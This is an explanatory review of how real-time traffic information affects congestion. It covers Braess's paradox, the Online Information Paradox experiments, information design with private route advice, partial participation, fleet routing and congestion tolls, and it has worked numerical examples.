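In their first study, Bittihn and Schadschneider tested four combinations of traffic and link length, giving all drivers the same kind of information in each test. Drivers who relied on memory settled into the equilibrium every time. Drivers with the app settled into it when traffic was light, but in heavier traffic they swung back and forth around it. In one case, the new link should have shortened trips, but it lengthened them when drivers used the app.

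In *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) then mixed the two kinds of driver. With 248 cars and a link that made the new route about 40 percent as long as the old ones, they varied the share of app users from none to all in steps of a quarter. The paradox appeared in all five mixes. Trips took about 764 time steps without the link and between roughly 895 and 978 with it, an increase of 17 to 28 percent. Almost nobody used one of the two old routes any more. Drivers changed route more often as the share of app users grew.

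The theory would predict this, because the slow pattern is an equilibrium. Drivers who know more about travel times have no reason to leave it, and better information may bring them to it sooner. The evidence is narrow, however. The mixed study covers one level of traffic on one symmetrical network, and its drivers follow fixed rules.

All of them also know that all three routes exist. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (2026) drops this assumption and lets the routes a traveller considers depend on what the traveller remembers and what a service brings up.

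## Do these effects appear when people choose routes?

Real drivers may not follow the rules programmed into simulations or reach the equilibrium assumed in theory, so researchers have asked volunteers to choose routes on a computer, in groups whose choices determine one another's travel times. Most of these experiments measure the social value of informing everyone, because they compare groups in which everyone can get incident information with groups in which no one can. Few vary the share of participants who are informed.

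### A simulated commuting corridor

An early study, *System performance and user response under real-time information* (Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan, 1991), simulated commuters in a congested corridor and varied the share who had an in-vehicle device supplying current traffic information. It also varied how strictly those commuters pursued the quickest route. The program moved vehicles in bundles, at speeds that depended on how crowded each stretch of road was. At every junction, commuters could switch route in response to the information they had.

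The simulation results indicated that congestion could ease if a small number of commuters had a device. Liu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues cite the simulation as an early sign of effects that they later proved. The program didn't force traffic into an equilibrium, so the improvement doesn't depend on that assumption. But the researchers chose the decision rules, so the simulation doesn't show whether people follow them.

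### Two routes with good and bad days

Rapoport and colleagues tested Lindsey and colleagues' theory on volunteers who chose repeatedly between two routes. Each route had one cost function for good conditions and another for bad ones. In one treatment participants learned the conditions on both routes before each round, and in the other they did not. Their earnings depended on how well they did.

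The researchers first had to rework the theory for small groups. In the original model a single driver has no effect on traffic, but in a laboratory each participant makes up a noticeable part of it, so anyone who changes route should expect to slow traffic on the new route.

As the theory predicted, information raised total costs when conditions on the two routes were perfectly correlated and lowered them when conditions were independent. Finding both effects is better evidence for the theory than finding the increase alone, because if the experiment had merely confused people with too much information, costs would have risen in both cases.

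Rapoport and colleagues found that participants who changed route more often earned less. They may have been switching, along with others, to whichever route had just been quick, or they may have understood the game least.

### The Online Information Paradox

Drivers often get incident news partway through a trip, for example from a sign at a junction. Unnikrishnan and Waller modelled this in 2009 and called the result *user equilibrium with recourse*. Drivers in their model know how often each road has an incident, but they learn whether a road has one now only at the junction just before it. They choose a routing policy, such as "go to the junction, take the short cut if it is clear, and otherwise carry on". Equilibrium means the same as before, with policies in place of routes.

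Unnikrishnan and Waller found that news on the way generally shortens trips, but they also constructed a network in which it lengthens them. Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox*, gave the exception its name and tested a similar network in the laboratory. It has the layout of Braess's network:

```
              B
            / ^ \
          /   |   \
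        A     |     D
          \   |   /
            \ | /
              C
```

Twelve drivers travel from A to D. With the following costs, the network reproduces every path cost that Wijayaratna and colleagues print:

- A to B, and C to D: 10 units each, however many drivers use them
- A to C, and B to D: one unit for every driver on the road
- C to B, the short cut: 1 unit when it is clear, and 20 units after an incident, which happens 20 percent of the time.

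Without information, the short cut has an expected cost of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 units. If the drivers split evenly between A-B-D and A-C-D, each has a cost of 10 + 6 = 16 units. Anyone who took the short cut would have an expected cost of 6 + 4.8 + 6 = 16.8 units, so nobody takes it.

Now put a sign at C that shows whether the short cut is clear. Let b be the number of drivers who take the road from A to B, so that 12 − b go to C. After an incident, everyone at C carries on to D and pays (12 − b) + 10 = 22 − b. On a clear day, drivers at C use the short cut until it no longer saves them anything, which happens when 9 drivers are on the road from B to D, because 1 + 9 = 10. The drivers who go to C therefore pay 22 − b in either state. Those who take the road to B pay 10 + b after an incident and 10 + 9 = 19 on a clear day, or on average

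0.2(10 + b) + 0.8 × 19 = 17.2 + 0.2b.

The two costs are equal when b = 4, and each traveller's cost is then 18 units instead of 16. Total cost rises from 192 to 216.

A planner would keep all drivers off the short cut, even when it is clear. If one driver at C takes it while the others keep to the even split, the rest of that driver's trip falls from 10 units to 1 + 7 = 8. But this adds one unit to the trip of each of the six drivers already on the road from B to D, so the total rises by 4. Uninformed drivers happen to choose the planner's pattern because the short cut is a bad gamble when they don't know whether it is clear. The sign tells them when it is clear, so they no longer have that reason to avoid it.

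With these costs, the sign lengthens the expected trip for any incident probability between 0 and 100 percent. The increase is largest, at about 2.2 units, when the probability is 16 percent, which is close to the 20 percent used in the experiment.

### The paradox in the laboratory

Wijayaratna and colleagues recruited 144 students and staff at an Australian university, whose average age was 22, and divided them into 12 groups of 12. Each group played 20 rounds without information, in which participants chose a whole route at the start, and 20 rounds with the sign, in which they chose one road at a time. Half of the groups played the rounds with the sign first. The incident occurred in 4 of every 20 rounds. Participants received 45 units a round minus the cost of their trip, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen round with the sign and one without it, at 25 Australian cents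 a unit.

The average cost of a trip rose from 17.6 units without the sign to 18.3 with it, an increase of 4 percent, compared with the 12.5 percent predicted in theory. Costs rose in 11 of the 12 groups and fell slightly in the other. Wijayaratna and colleagues describe the paradox as statistically significant in those 11, but the tests they print are for all groups together, where the result is clear. In one of the 11, total cost rose by only 2.6 units, which would mean little on its own because total cost without the sign varied from round to round with a standard deviation of 35.

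The sign also gave drivers who saw it a small advantage. Judging by the average costs of the routes, participants who went to C had costs of about 17.8 units, compared with about 18.2 for those who took the road to B. The information therefore had a positive relative value but a negative social value, and both groups had higher costs than the average without the sign.

The average hides opposite effects in the two states. The average numbers on each route imply roughly these costs per driver:

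| | Without the sign (units) | With the sign (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rounds | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| Incident rounds | 20.2 | 16.7 |

In theory the sign should raise costs in incident rounds too, from 16 to 16.7. It lowered them in the experiment because participants without information did not all avoid the short cut. On average 1.8 of the 12 took it, and after an incident each of them incurred a cost of about 34 units. These high costs also made total cost less predictable without the sign. Its standard deviation from round to round was 25 units without the sign and 15 with it.

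Participants slowly learned to avoid the short cut. In the last three rounds the average cost was 16.2 units without the sign, close to the predicted 16, and 18.3 with it. So with practice the paradox grew to about the size the theory predicts. Three rounds from each group are not much evidence, but the experimenters stopped at 20 rounds because people in a pilot said more would strain them. Rapoport and colleagues used 80 rounds per treatment, though with only two routes to choose from.

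Participants had to consider only their own travel cost, whereas real drivers also care about tolls, reliability and the type of road. The researchers also chose a network that they knew could produce the paradox, and they stress that information received during a trip generally makes networks more efficient.

Wijayaratna and colleagues also describe an experiment by Knorr, Chmura and Schreckenberg in which people chose between a toll road and a free one. Giving all drivers information did not significantly benefit any of them.

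### Incident news that shortened trips

Lu, Gao and Ben-Elia (2011), in *Information impacts on route choice and learning behavior in a congested network*, used the same layout and found the opposite. Drivers start at one corner, choose between two roads, and may pass a sign in front of a short cut called Park Avenue. On one day in four, an incident on Park Avenue raises the delay each car adds from 3 minutes to 55. The two interstate highways take 80 minutes plus 1 minute per car, and the two local roads take 4 minutes per car.

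For a group of six drivers, Lu and colleagues calculated an equilibrium travel time of 98.65 minutes without the sign and 96.25 with it. Their formulas imply that, without the sign, an average of 2.4 drivers use Park Avenue, where the trip takes 67 minutes on clear days and 193 after an incident. With the sign, all six drivers pass it and use Park Avenue when it is clear, but only one uses it after an incident. The average trip becomes about 6 minutes longer on clear days, because Park Avenue is more crowded, and 28 minutes shorter after an incident.

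Clear days therefore get slower in both networks, because the sign draws drivers to the short cut. On incident days, news can save more time on Park Avenue, where uninformed drivers get caught in the incident and delay one another severely. In Wijayaratna and colleagues' network, uninformed drivers ought to stay off the short cut, so they have no incident delay to avoid, and an incident adds a fixed delay that doesn't depend on the traffic. The same contrast between fixed delays and capacity incidents appeared on two parallel routes.

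In Lu and colleagues' experiment, trips shortened by far more than the predicted 2.4 minutes. Each person in two groups of six made 60 trips without the sign and then 60 with it. People in one group learned after each trip only how long their own routes had taken, and their average time fell from 105.3 minutes to 92.7. People in the other group also saw the times on routes they had not taken, and their average fell from 116 minutes to 96.8.

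Feedback about the other routes made trips longer in both conditions, though the difference was statistically significant only in the condition with a sign. With this feedback, more participants chose Park Avenue, and traffic moved closer to the equilibrium. Trips got longer because the equilibrium does not give the shortest average trip. If one of the six drivers stays on the safe route on a clear day, the average trip takes 88 minutes instead of 92.

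This was a pilot with only 12 participants. Every group did the trips without the sign first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants received 30 dollars however they drove, because the researchers did not want them to treat commuting as a contest. This also gave participants less reason to think hard about each trip.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2012) acknowledged that the pilot had been too small for statistical significance. Their larger follow-up, reported in *The Effect of Real-Time Information on Travelers' Route Choice Behaviors*, had eight sessions of 16 students who each made 120 trips. Four sessions had a sign and four did not, so practice could not bias the comparison in favour of the sign. The network was also different. Drivers chose between a safe road and a branch that divided into a fast interstate and a detour, with the sign at the point where the branch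 divided. An incident, again on one day in four, raised the delay per car on the interstate from half a minute to 27.5 minutes.

The average trip took 60 minutes without the sign and 42 with it, and travel times varied less with the sign. About 90 percent of participants who had the sign took the interstate when it was clear and the detour when it was not. Lu and colleagues calculated equilibrium times of 51.5 minutes without the sign and 41.5 with it, although their formulas seem to give about 43 for the second. Braess's paradox can't occur in this network because each route has a road of its own.

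### Uninformed people do worse than the theory assumes

| Experiment | Without news, predicted | Without news, observed | With news, predicted | With news, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Information Paradox (cost units) | 16.0 | 17.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Park Avenue pilot, feedback on own route (minutes) | 98.7 | 105.3 | 96.3 | 92.7 |
| Park Avenue pilot, feedback on all routes (minutes) | 98.7 | 116.0 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
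| Follow-up with a safe road (minutes) | 51.5 | 60 | 41.5 | 42 |

Groups with incident news came within 4 percent of the predicted equilibrium in every row, while groups without it did between 7 and 18 percent worse than predicted. This is probably because working out the average cost of a risky road from a string of good and bad trips is harder than reading a sign. In all of these experiments, some uninformed participants took the risky road more often than the theory predicts. In the follow-up, for example, an average of 7 out of 16 took the safe road, rather than the predicted 9.

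Incident news therefore protects people from misjudging a risk, a benefit that the equilibrium models leave out. In the experiment on the paradox, this benefit offset roughly two thirds of the predicted harm. In the Park Avenue pilot, the benefit was probably larger than the gain the theory predicts, though practice may account for some of it.

The benefit should shrink as people get to know the roads, and it nearly vanished in the last rounds of Wijayaratna and colleagues' experiment. In the follow-up by Lu and colleagues, participants without the sign gradually moved to the safe road, but too few of them were using it even after 120 trips. Equilibrium calculations may therefore understate the value of incident news to visitors but be about right for experienced commuters.

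### When drivers overreact at first

Learning can also turn a loss into a gain. Noussair and Qiao (2026), in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, studied information about past traffic, like the typical delays by time of day that a map service shows. Their experiment has no incidents. Six drivers choose between two routes for 40 rounds. Each driver's cost is one unit for every car on route a, or two units for every car on route b. The drivers do best when four take route a and two take route b, which costs each of them 4 units. This split is also the equilibrium, so the only loss comes from failing to reach it. One driver too many on either route raises the average cost to 4.5 units.

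Noussair and Qiao had 48 groups of six drivers in China and the United States choose routes with nobody informed, with three drivers informed and with all six informed, in different orders. All drivers learned their own result after each round, but only informed drivers also learned how many had taken each route. The table, from their *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025), gives average costs for the first two treatments each group played. It leaves out the third because by then experience had improved the results of groups without information.

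| Average cost (units) | Nobody informed | Half informed | Everybody informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 rounds | 4.60 | 4.57 | 4.72 |
| Last 10 rounds | 4.56 | 4.44 | 4.34 |
| All 40 rounds | 4.58 | 4.52 | 4.51 |

Early on, informing everyone was worse than informing no one, but by the last ten rounds it was better. Both differences were statistically significant, though the three treatments did not differ significantly over all 40 rounds.

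Noussair and Qiao attribute the early loss to overreaction. When all six drivers see that route b was quicker in the last round, too many of them move there at once. In the first ten rounds, the number of drivers on route a therefore fluctuated more when everybody was informed than when nobody was. It fluctuated less in the last ten, after informed drivers had learned not to switch to whichever route had just been quicker. Uninformed drivers hardly improved.

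When half of the drivers were informed, they paid about the same as the uninformed in the first ten rounds and less in the last ten (4.37 units against 4.48), so the relative value of information was never clearly negative. The learning models that Noussair and Qiao simulated had predicted that informed drivers would do worse, because they would all chase the same route. Blackwell's argument allows for that prediction, since it guarantees only that information can't hurt someone who uses it well, and the simulated drivers used it badly.

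The best share of drivers to inform is less certain. In the 12 American groups, average costs in the last ten rounds were 4.38 with half of the drivers informed and 4.48 with all of them informed, but the difference was not significant. In the 36 Chinese groups, informing everyone was significantly better than informing half in those rounds. When participants could buy the information in a further part of the experiment, 17 groups ended up with nobody informed, 12 with one informed driver and 12 with all six. Average costs didn't differ significantly between these three outcomes either.

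Two other experiments support some of these findings. In *Experimental Studies for Traffic Incident Management*, a 2019 report from California's transport department, Caltrans, an average of 39 people at a time drove simulated vehicles along a freeway with a single exit to an alternative road. Each driver started a round with 14 dollars and lost 15 cents for every second it took to arrive. A sign before the exit described any incident in words. In the first rounds it was hard to predict how many drivers would leave the freeway, but the drivers learned quickly, and in later rounds traffic was predictable and performed well.

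Too many drivers also left the freeway in rounds with no incident, and Caltrans found that showing a message significantly reduced this as well. A blank sign can mean that the road is clear or that nobody has reported anything yet, so drivers still have to guess which.

In *Road Traffic Congestion and Public Information*, participants chose a departure time for a trip through a bottleneck. Different groups received different amounts of public information about how many people had left at each time in earlier rounds. The amount of information made no visible difference, and costs were close to the predicted ones at every level of information. Information about earlier rounds can help only when people would otherwise fail to coordinate, and these groups coordinated without it.

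### Evidence from real roads

Experiments on real roads mostly show what information does for the person who gets it. In *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* (2020), participants drove repeatedly between five pairs of places, choosing between two routes for each pair, and received updated figures for the average travel time and its variability. The information raised what the study calls behavioural rationality by an average of 10 percent and made participants less likely to stick to a route out of habit. An experiment like this can reveal something about the relative value of information but not its social value, because a handful of drivers doesn't change the traffic.

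There is much less evidence on whole networks. Lu and colleagues cite a 1999 evaluation of electronic signs in the Netherlands by Kraan and others, who found that broadcasting expected travel times can improve network performance. The evaluation predates navigation apps, and a sign reaches everyone who drives past it, so the evaluation can't be used to measure how the effect changes with the share of drivers who are informed.

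Much of the recent debate is about apps that send drivers through residential streets. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) describes the resulting noise, pollution and road damage, and the extra repair costs for local authorities. Its evidence is press coverage, including a 2017 *New York Times* article, and it doesn't measure traffic.

*Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulates traffic and air pollution in the Swiss village of Schattdorf, with between 0 and 15 percent of vehicles looking for a faster route in every six-minute interval. Without rerouting, residents' exposure to nitrogen dioxide was highest in a cluster of streets in the south-west of the village. That cluster largely disappeared when 5 percent of vehicles rerouted. Higher percentages made little further difference because the vehicles with a faster alternative had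 already taken it. For a similar reason, informing more drivers on the two-route network has no effect once the informed share is above the equal-cost share.

Rerouting helped residents in this case by spreading traffic over several parallel streets. The result comes from one run for one village, and a village with only a main road would gain little. The simulation measures pollution at people's homes, not travel time, so it doesn't show whether the detours shortened trips overall.

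Even good data on app users would not be enough to find the social value of incident information. Comparing the travel times of drivers with and without the app estimates the relative value at best. Once the informed share reaches the equal-cost share, the two groups take equally long whether the app has helped everyone or harmed everyone. At that share, the app saved every driver 18 seconds in the capacity incident and delayed every driver by 50 seconds in the snow example. The comparison is also biased if people who install the app drive at different times or on different roads from those who don't.

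Traffic counts on side streets have a similar weakness. A quiet street can become much busier while total travel time falls, if the drivers who moved there have relieved a blocked main road. The count records the extra traffic, which matters to the people who live on the street, but not the time saved elsewhere.

To measure the social value of alerts, researchers would need the travel times of all vehicles in an area, including those without the app, on days with alerts and on comparable days without them. The cleanest way would be to choose at random which incidents the service announces. To find the best share of drivers to inform, they would also have to vary at random how many drivers receive each alert. The experiment would withhold useful news from some drivers, and it would have to run long enough for people to adjust, since the first and last rounds of laboratory experiments can show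 opposite effects.

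## Can total delay be cut by limiting, tailoring or pricing information?

When the share of informed drivers is the best one for everyone together, uninformed drivers can still save time by getting incident information. In the fixed-delay example that share is 20 percent, and another driver who gets the app saves 0.48 minutes a trip. If the app is free, drivers keep joining until the whole benefit is gone.

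### Charging for access

A fee can keep the share of drivers who have the app at its best level. If the app costs the equivalent of 0.48 minutes (29 seconds) a trip, drivers gain by subscribing while fewer than 20 percent have it, and by cancelling while more do. The average trip then stays at 23.704 minutes instead of 23.8. The same rule, which sets the fee equal to the relative value at the best share, gives a fee of less than 6 seconds a trip in the capacity incident and 3 minutes 20 seconds in the snow example, if a unit of time in that example is 20 minutes.

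The whole saving goes to whoever collects the fee, though. In the fixed-delay example, subscribers save 0.48 minutes but pay a fee worth the same amount, and everyone else's trip still takes 23.8 minutes. Drivers gain only if the fee revenue is returned to them.

If information never changes the uninformed driver's time, as with a fixed delay, the fee that brings a seller the most revenue also gives the shortest average trip. Subscribers will pay a fee equal to the uninformed driver's time minus the informed driver's, so revenue per driver on the road equals the uninformed driver's time minus the average time. In the capacity incident, uninformed drivers gain when others subscribe, but the seller can't charge them for it, so only 16 percent of drivers subscribe when 29 percent would be best. In the snow example, uninformed drivers lose when others subscribe, and the seller ignores that loss,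 so one driver in six subscribes when one in nine would be best.

A lottery would avoid the fee. If the app sent incident information to a randomly chosen fifth of all drivers each day, traffic would be the same as with a fixed group of subscribers, and every driver would save about 6 seconds a trip on average. This would also address the complaint that a fixed group benefits at the expense of people without the app. But on any given day, four fifths of users would get no information.

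### Advice instead of news

An app can also give every driver only partial information about incidents. For example, it could privately recommend different routes to different drivers, based on whether there has been an incident. Economists call the choice of what to reveal, and to whom, information design.

Drivers can ignore a recommendation, so it must satisfy the *obedience constraint*, which requires that no other route have a shorter expected time, given what the recommendation implies about the state of the roads. Ambrogio and colleagues proved that whatever messages a service might send, some set of recommendations that meets this constraint produces the same traffic, so only such recommendations need to be considered. This is a version of the revelation principle from economics.

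In the fixed-delay example, a planner would put 3,667 of the 5,000 vehicles on route 1 on a normal day and 2,667 after an incident. Suppose the app recommends routes at random in those proportions, and all drivers know this.

A driver advised to take route 1 can work out that there is a 15 percent chance of an incident. Route 1 is a minute quicker than route 2 on normal days and two minutes slower after an incident, so following the advice saves about half a minute on average.

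The advice "route 2" goes to 1,333 drivers on a normal day and to 2,333 after an incident. Normal days are four times as common, so a driver who gets this advice puts the chance of an incident at 30 percent. Following it loses the driver one minute on a normal day and saves two minutes after an incident, an expected loss of about 5 seconds. The driver would therefore take route 1, and the plan fails.

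It only just fails. If the app sends about 30 more vehicles to route 1 on both kinds of day, the advice to take route 2 becomes worth following, and the average trip takes 23.694 minutes, compared with the planner's 23.693. Private advice moves only 1,000 vehicles between the routes when the state changes, half as many as full disclosure, because no driver learns enough to want to switch more often.

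The next table gives the best that obeyed advice can do in each of the three examples.

| Average trip | Capacity incident (minutes) | Fixed delay (minutes) | Shared disruption (time units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody informed | 23.941 | 23.800 | 1.125 |
| Everybody informed | 23.640 | 23.800 | 1.167 |
| Socially best share informed | 23.637 | 23.704 | 1.111 |
| Best private advice to everybody | 23.622 | 23.694 | 1.076 |
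| Planner who assigns routes | 23.579 | 23.693 | 0.944 |

Private advice is the best of the four in every column, but on the first two networks it beats a well-chosen informed share by a second or less. The difference is noticeable only in the snow example, where advice saves 58 seconds on a 22.5-minute trip, compared with 17 seconds from informing one driver in nine. When drivers are either informed or uninformed, the uninformed must find the two routes equally good on average, which ties traffic on clear days to traffic on snowy days. With advice, only the drivers asked to take route 2 need a reason to accept it, and the app can give them one by sending that message more often when it snows.

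### When advice can match a planner

Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como (2023), in *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, worked out when obeyed advice can reproduce the planner's traffic exactly on two routes. Suppose that travel times rise in straight lines and that incidents only add fixed delays. Let x be the free-flow time of route 1 minus that of route 2 on a given day, and let a₁ and a₂ be the minutes of congestion on each route if all the traffic used it. As long as the planner would always use both routes, advice can achieve the planner's pattern if and only if

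−E[x²]/(2a₁) ≤ E[x] ≤ E[x²]/(2a₂),

where E is the average over days. In the fixed-delay example x is −2 on normal days and 4 after an incident, which gives an average of −0.8. The lower limit is −6.4/10, or −0.64, so the condition narrowly fails, and this is why the app had to adjust its advice. With a delay of anywhere from about 6.5 to 22 minutes, the condition would hold.

Advice works better on a less predictable network. If nothing were uncertain, a driver sent to the slower road would know it was slower and would leave it. When conditions are uncertain, the driver has reason to think the recommended road may be faster today. In the two-road example of Ambrogio and colleagues, travel time under the best advice falls as one road's free-flow time becomes more variable. It equals the travel time under the planner's choice once the free-flow time is at least 0.6 above or below its average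 each day.

The capacity incident lacks this kind of uncertainty. Route 1's free-flow time is always 2 minutes shorter, so under the planner's pattern route 1 is a minute quicker whether or not there is a crash. No driver would follow advice to take route 2 under that pattern, and the best time achievable with advice that drivers would follow is 23.622 minutes.

The planner's pattern is harder to reach with more than two routes. It can still be reached on parallel roads if their average free-flow times are equal and their delays are unrelated. But Ambrogio and colleagues give an example with three roads in which a random event either slows or speeds up roads 1 and 2, with a somewhat larger effect on road 2, and leaves road 3 unaffected. A driver advised to take road 1 infers that it is probably a good day, when road 2 is even better, and so takes road 2.

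### When only some drivers take part

Many people won't use the app. Zhu and Savla (2020), in *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*, let a fixed share of drivers receive messages while the rest choose by the prior alone, knowing how the messages work. In one of their examples, read here as minutes and thousands of vehicles, 5 thousand vehicles choose between two routes. On 60 percent of days the routes take 5 + 4f₁ and 25 + 2f₂ minutes, where f₁ and f₂ are the traffic on each. On the other 40 percent they take 20 + f₁ and 15 + 2f₂. Their equilibrium conditions and optimal recommendations give these average trips:

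| Share taking part | Participants learn the true state (minutes) | Participants get the best private advice (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.67 | 22.67 |
| 25% | 22.57 | 22.27 |
| 50% | 23.04 | 21.93 |
| 75% | 23.67 | 21.93 |
| 100% | 23.67 | 21.93 |

When participants get full information about incidents, the average trip is shortest if a sixth of drivers take part. If two thirds take part, it is a minute longer than if nobody had the information. If the service must send all participants the same message, its best option once half of all drivers take part is to send no useful information.

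With the best private advice, the average trip never gets longer as more drivers use the service. Zhu and Savla proved this for parallel routes with any travel times that don't fall with traffic, provided that the service uses a single split of recommendations in each state. They also showed that more complicated advice does no better on two routes whose travel times are linear in traffic. The proof shows that a service with more users than it planned for can send the extra ones recommendations that reproduce what they would have done without the app, so traffic stays the same. This seems the most useful practical result about private advice, because a service rarely controls how many people install it.

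### Keeping traffic off side streets

A transport authority may want to limit traffic on certain roads rather than minimise the average travel time. Some cities have started to tell information providers how much traffic residential streets should carry. Wu and Amin (2019), in *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State*, asked how an authority could limit spillover, which they define as the average amount by which traffic on the alternative route exceeds a chosen threshold.

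Their example is a version of the capacity incident. The main route takes 15 + f minutes normally and 15 + 3f after an incident, which happens on 30 percent of days. The alternative takes 20 + 2f. In total, 10 thousand vehicles travel, and the authority wants at most 2.5 thousand of them on the alternative.

When incidents are rare enough, it is best to announce nothing, because uninformed drivers stay below the threshold on their own. In this example they don't, and the best signal depends on how many drivers receive it. If up to 13 percent do, the authority can report every incident accurately. Above that share, it should leave some incidents unannounced but never give a false alarm. If a quarter or more of drivers receive the signal, it should announce only 53 percent of incidents.

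| | Days above the threshold | Average spillover (thousand vehicles) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 100% | 0.56 | 26.11 |
| Everybody knows the state | 30% | 0.75 | 25.33 |
| Best signal, at least 25% receive it | 16% | 0.40 | 25.80 |

These figures follow from Wu and Amin's formulas, which give a 28 percent reduction in spillover from the no-information case, although Wu and Amin report 18 percent. The signal protects the side street and makes the average trip shorter than with no information, but 28 seconds longer than with full information.

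Some drivers lose more time than that average. On about one day in seven, the authority hides an incident it knows about, and the main route takes 37.5 minutes while the alternative takes 25. Drivers in the model accept this because the signal is still right often enough to be worth using, but anyone who later found out would have a reasonable grievance.

Wu and Amin also found that the average trip is shortest under their signal when only 13 percent of drivers receive it. Those drivers do better than everyone else, so if access is open, others keep joining until at least 25 percent receive the signal and the advantage is gone.

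### Rewarding drivers who try the uncertain road

So far the service has always known the state of the roads, but a real one may learn it only when somebody drives there. In *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing*, Meigs, Parise and colleagues (2020) studied a limited number of drivers who repeatedly choose between a safe road and a risky one of unknown condition. A driver who tries the risky road learns its condition, and so does the service.

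An invented example with their two-trip formulas shows the difficulty. Twenty drivers each make two trips. The safe road always takes 30 minutes. The risky road takes 3 minutes for every driver on it if it is in good condition, and 60 minutes for every driver on it if it isn't. Its condition is the same for both trips.

If the service shares everything it learns and the road turns out to be good, drivers move onto it until it too takes 30 minutes, and the person who tested it gets nothing for the risk. So nobody will test it unless the chance that it is good is at least 53 percent, which makes the first trip worthwhile on its own. If the tester keeps the discovery private, a 36 percent chance is enough, because a good road would give the tester a 3-minute trip the next time. But then the other 19 drivers never benefit from a good road.

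The best policy is partial sharing. With a 40 percent chance that the road is good, the tester expects to lose 7.2 minutes on the first trip. To make up for this, the second trip on a good road must take no more than 12 minutes, so only four drivers, including the tester, can use it. Total travel time would be lowest with five, so the limit of four adds little to it. Meigs and colleagues found that partial sharing is also best in an endless series of trips with a risky road whose condition changes over time. Drivers on the safe road can then learn from how many others have switched, which the service must also allow for.

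### Why drivers might not follow the advice

The advice only works if some drivers take the slower road. In the fixed-delay example, the best advice sends drivers to the slower road on about 32 percent of trips. After an incident, it sends more than half of them onto the blocked route, where the trip takes two minutes longer. Ambrogio and colleagues reply that the advice is fair in expectation, because drivers making the same trip all have the same chance of each recommendation. This is a good answer to the charge of favouritism, but it doesn't help much with a driver who compares routes with a neighbour after work and for whom following the advice was only just worthwhile.

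**Differing beliefs.** Whether drivers follow advice depends on what they believe about incidents. In the fixed-delay example, the advice "route 2" is barely worth following for a driver who knows that incidents happen on one day in five, and anyone who thinks they are much rarer will ignore it. Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, required advice to be worth following for every belief within a given distance of the designer's own. They proved that average travel time under the best such advice never falls as that distance grows. In 100 randomly generated five-road networks, average travel time rose with the distance. On some of them, once the distance was large enough, a service limited to a few preset traffic patterns had no advice that everyone would follow.

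Whatever drivers believe, they have no reason to disobey advice that recommends the traffic pattern fully informed drivers would choose, because it puts each of them on a quickest route every day. But this advice causes as much delay as full disclosure. In the fixed-delay example, a smaller margin of safety adds little delay. Advice that also convinces drivers who think incidents happen on only one day in ten gives an average trip of 23.708 minutes, which is less than a second longer than under the best advice but no better than informing a fifth of drivers.

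A rival app that reports the true state for free undercuts any access fee. It also weakens private advice, because its users know when the recommended road is slower. In the fixed-delay example, once 40 percent of drivers learn the truth elsewhere, they keep the two routes equally fast in both states. Any advice the remaining drivers would follow then leaves traffic unchanged, and the average trip returns to 23.8 minutes. A service that kept recommending slower roads would presumably also lose users to one that didn't. Cianfanelli and colleagues leave competition between information providers to future research.

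To choose a fee or a set of recommendations, a designer needs to know the travel time of every road at every level of traffic in every state, the probability of each state, the share of drivers who take part and what they believe. Even then, the calculation can be too hard. Griesbach and colleagues cite a proof by Bhaskar and others that, when incidents add fixed delays on a general network, no efficient method can guarantee a public signal within a third of the best one, unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. Small cases are manageable. Zhu and Savla reduced the case of two routes, with travel times that rise linearly with traffic, to a standard optimisation problem. In their tests on up to five parallel routes, the computing time seemed to grow exponentially with the number of routes.

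### Fleets under one operator

A delivery company that chooses routes for all its vans doesn't need to persuade them, and it has a reason to care about some of the congestion they cause, since each van delays the others. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information*, modelled a fleet that shares a network with ordinary drivers, when the operator and the drivers receive different private messages about the state. They proved that an equilibrium exists if travel times are convex in traffic, and that it is unique if they also don't curve too sharply. Straight-line travel times meet both conditions. Uniqueness matters to anyone designing messages because each design then has one predictable result. The paper doesn't address whether a fleet shortens the average trip.

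The two-route network on a normal day suggests that a fleet operator often won't cut total delay. The operator would like fewer of its vehicles on route 1 than selfish drivers would put there. But whenever it moves one to route 2, an ordinary driver switches to route 1, because the two routes must take equally long while ordinary drivers use both. By the equilibrium conditions, a fleet with up to 60 percent of all traffic leaves travel times unchanged. With a larger fleet, no ordinary drivers are left on route 2 to switch, so the operator starts to bring traffic closer to the planner's pattern.

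### Road tolls

A toll removes the congestion externality, whereas limits, fees and advice only work around it. Suppose that on each road, in each state, every driver pays a toll equal to the value of the delay that the trip adds for other people, f × t′(f). The driver's total cost, time plus toll, then equals the increase in total travel time caused by one more vehicle.

With these tolls, the potential function equals total travel time, because it adds up each vehicle's full contribution to that time. An equilibrium still minimises this function, so drivers choosing their own routes produce the shortest average trip that their information allows. Informing one more driver only loosens the limit on how traffic can respond to the state, so it cannot raise total travel time. That driver's gain, counting time and tolls, equals the fall in total travel time.

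In the snow example with tolls, informing everyone now shortens the average trip from 0.958 to 0.944, and there is no longer any need to limit access. In the fixed-delay example with tolls, the app stops being worth getting when 20 percent of drivers have it, which is also the socially best share, and further users do no harm.

Only the difference between the tolls on the two routes affects route choice. In the capacity incident, the right difference is one extra minute on route 1, both on normal days and after a crash. In the snow example, it is an extra two thirds of a time unit on route 1, whatever the weather. A fixed toll is enough on both networks because the incident doesn't change the free-flow times.

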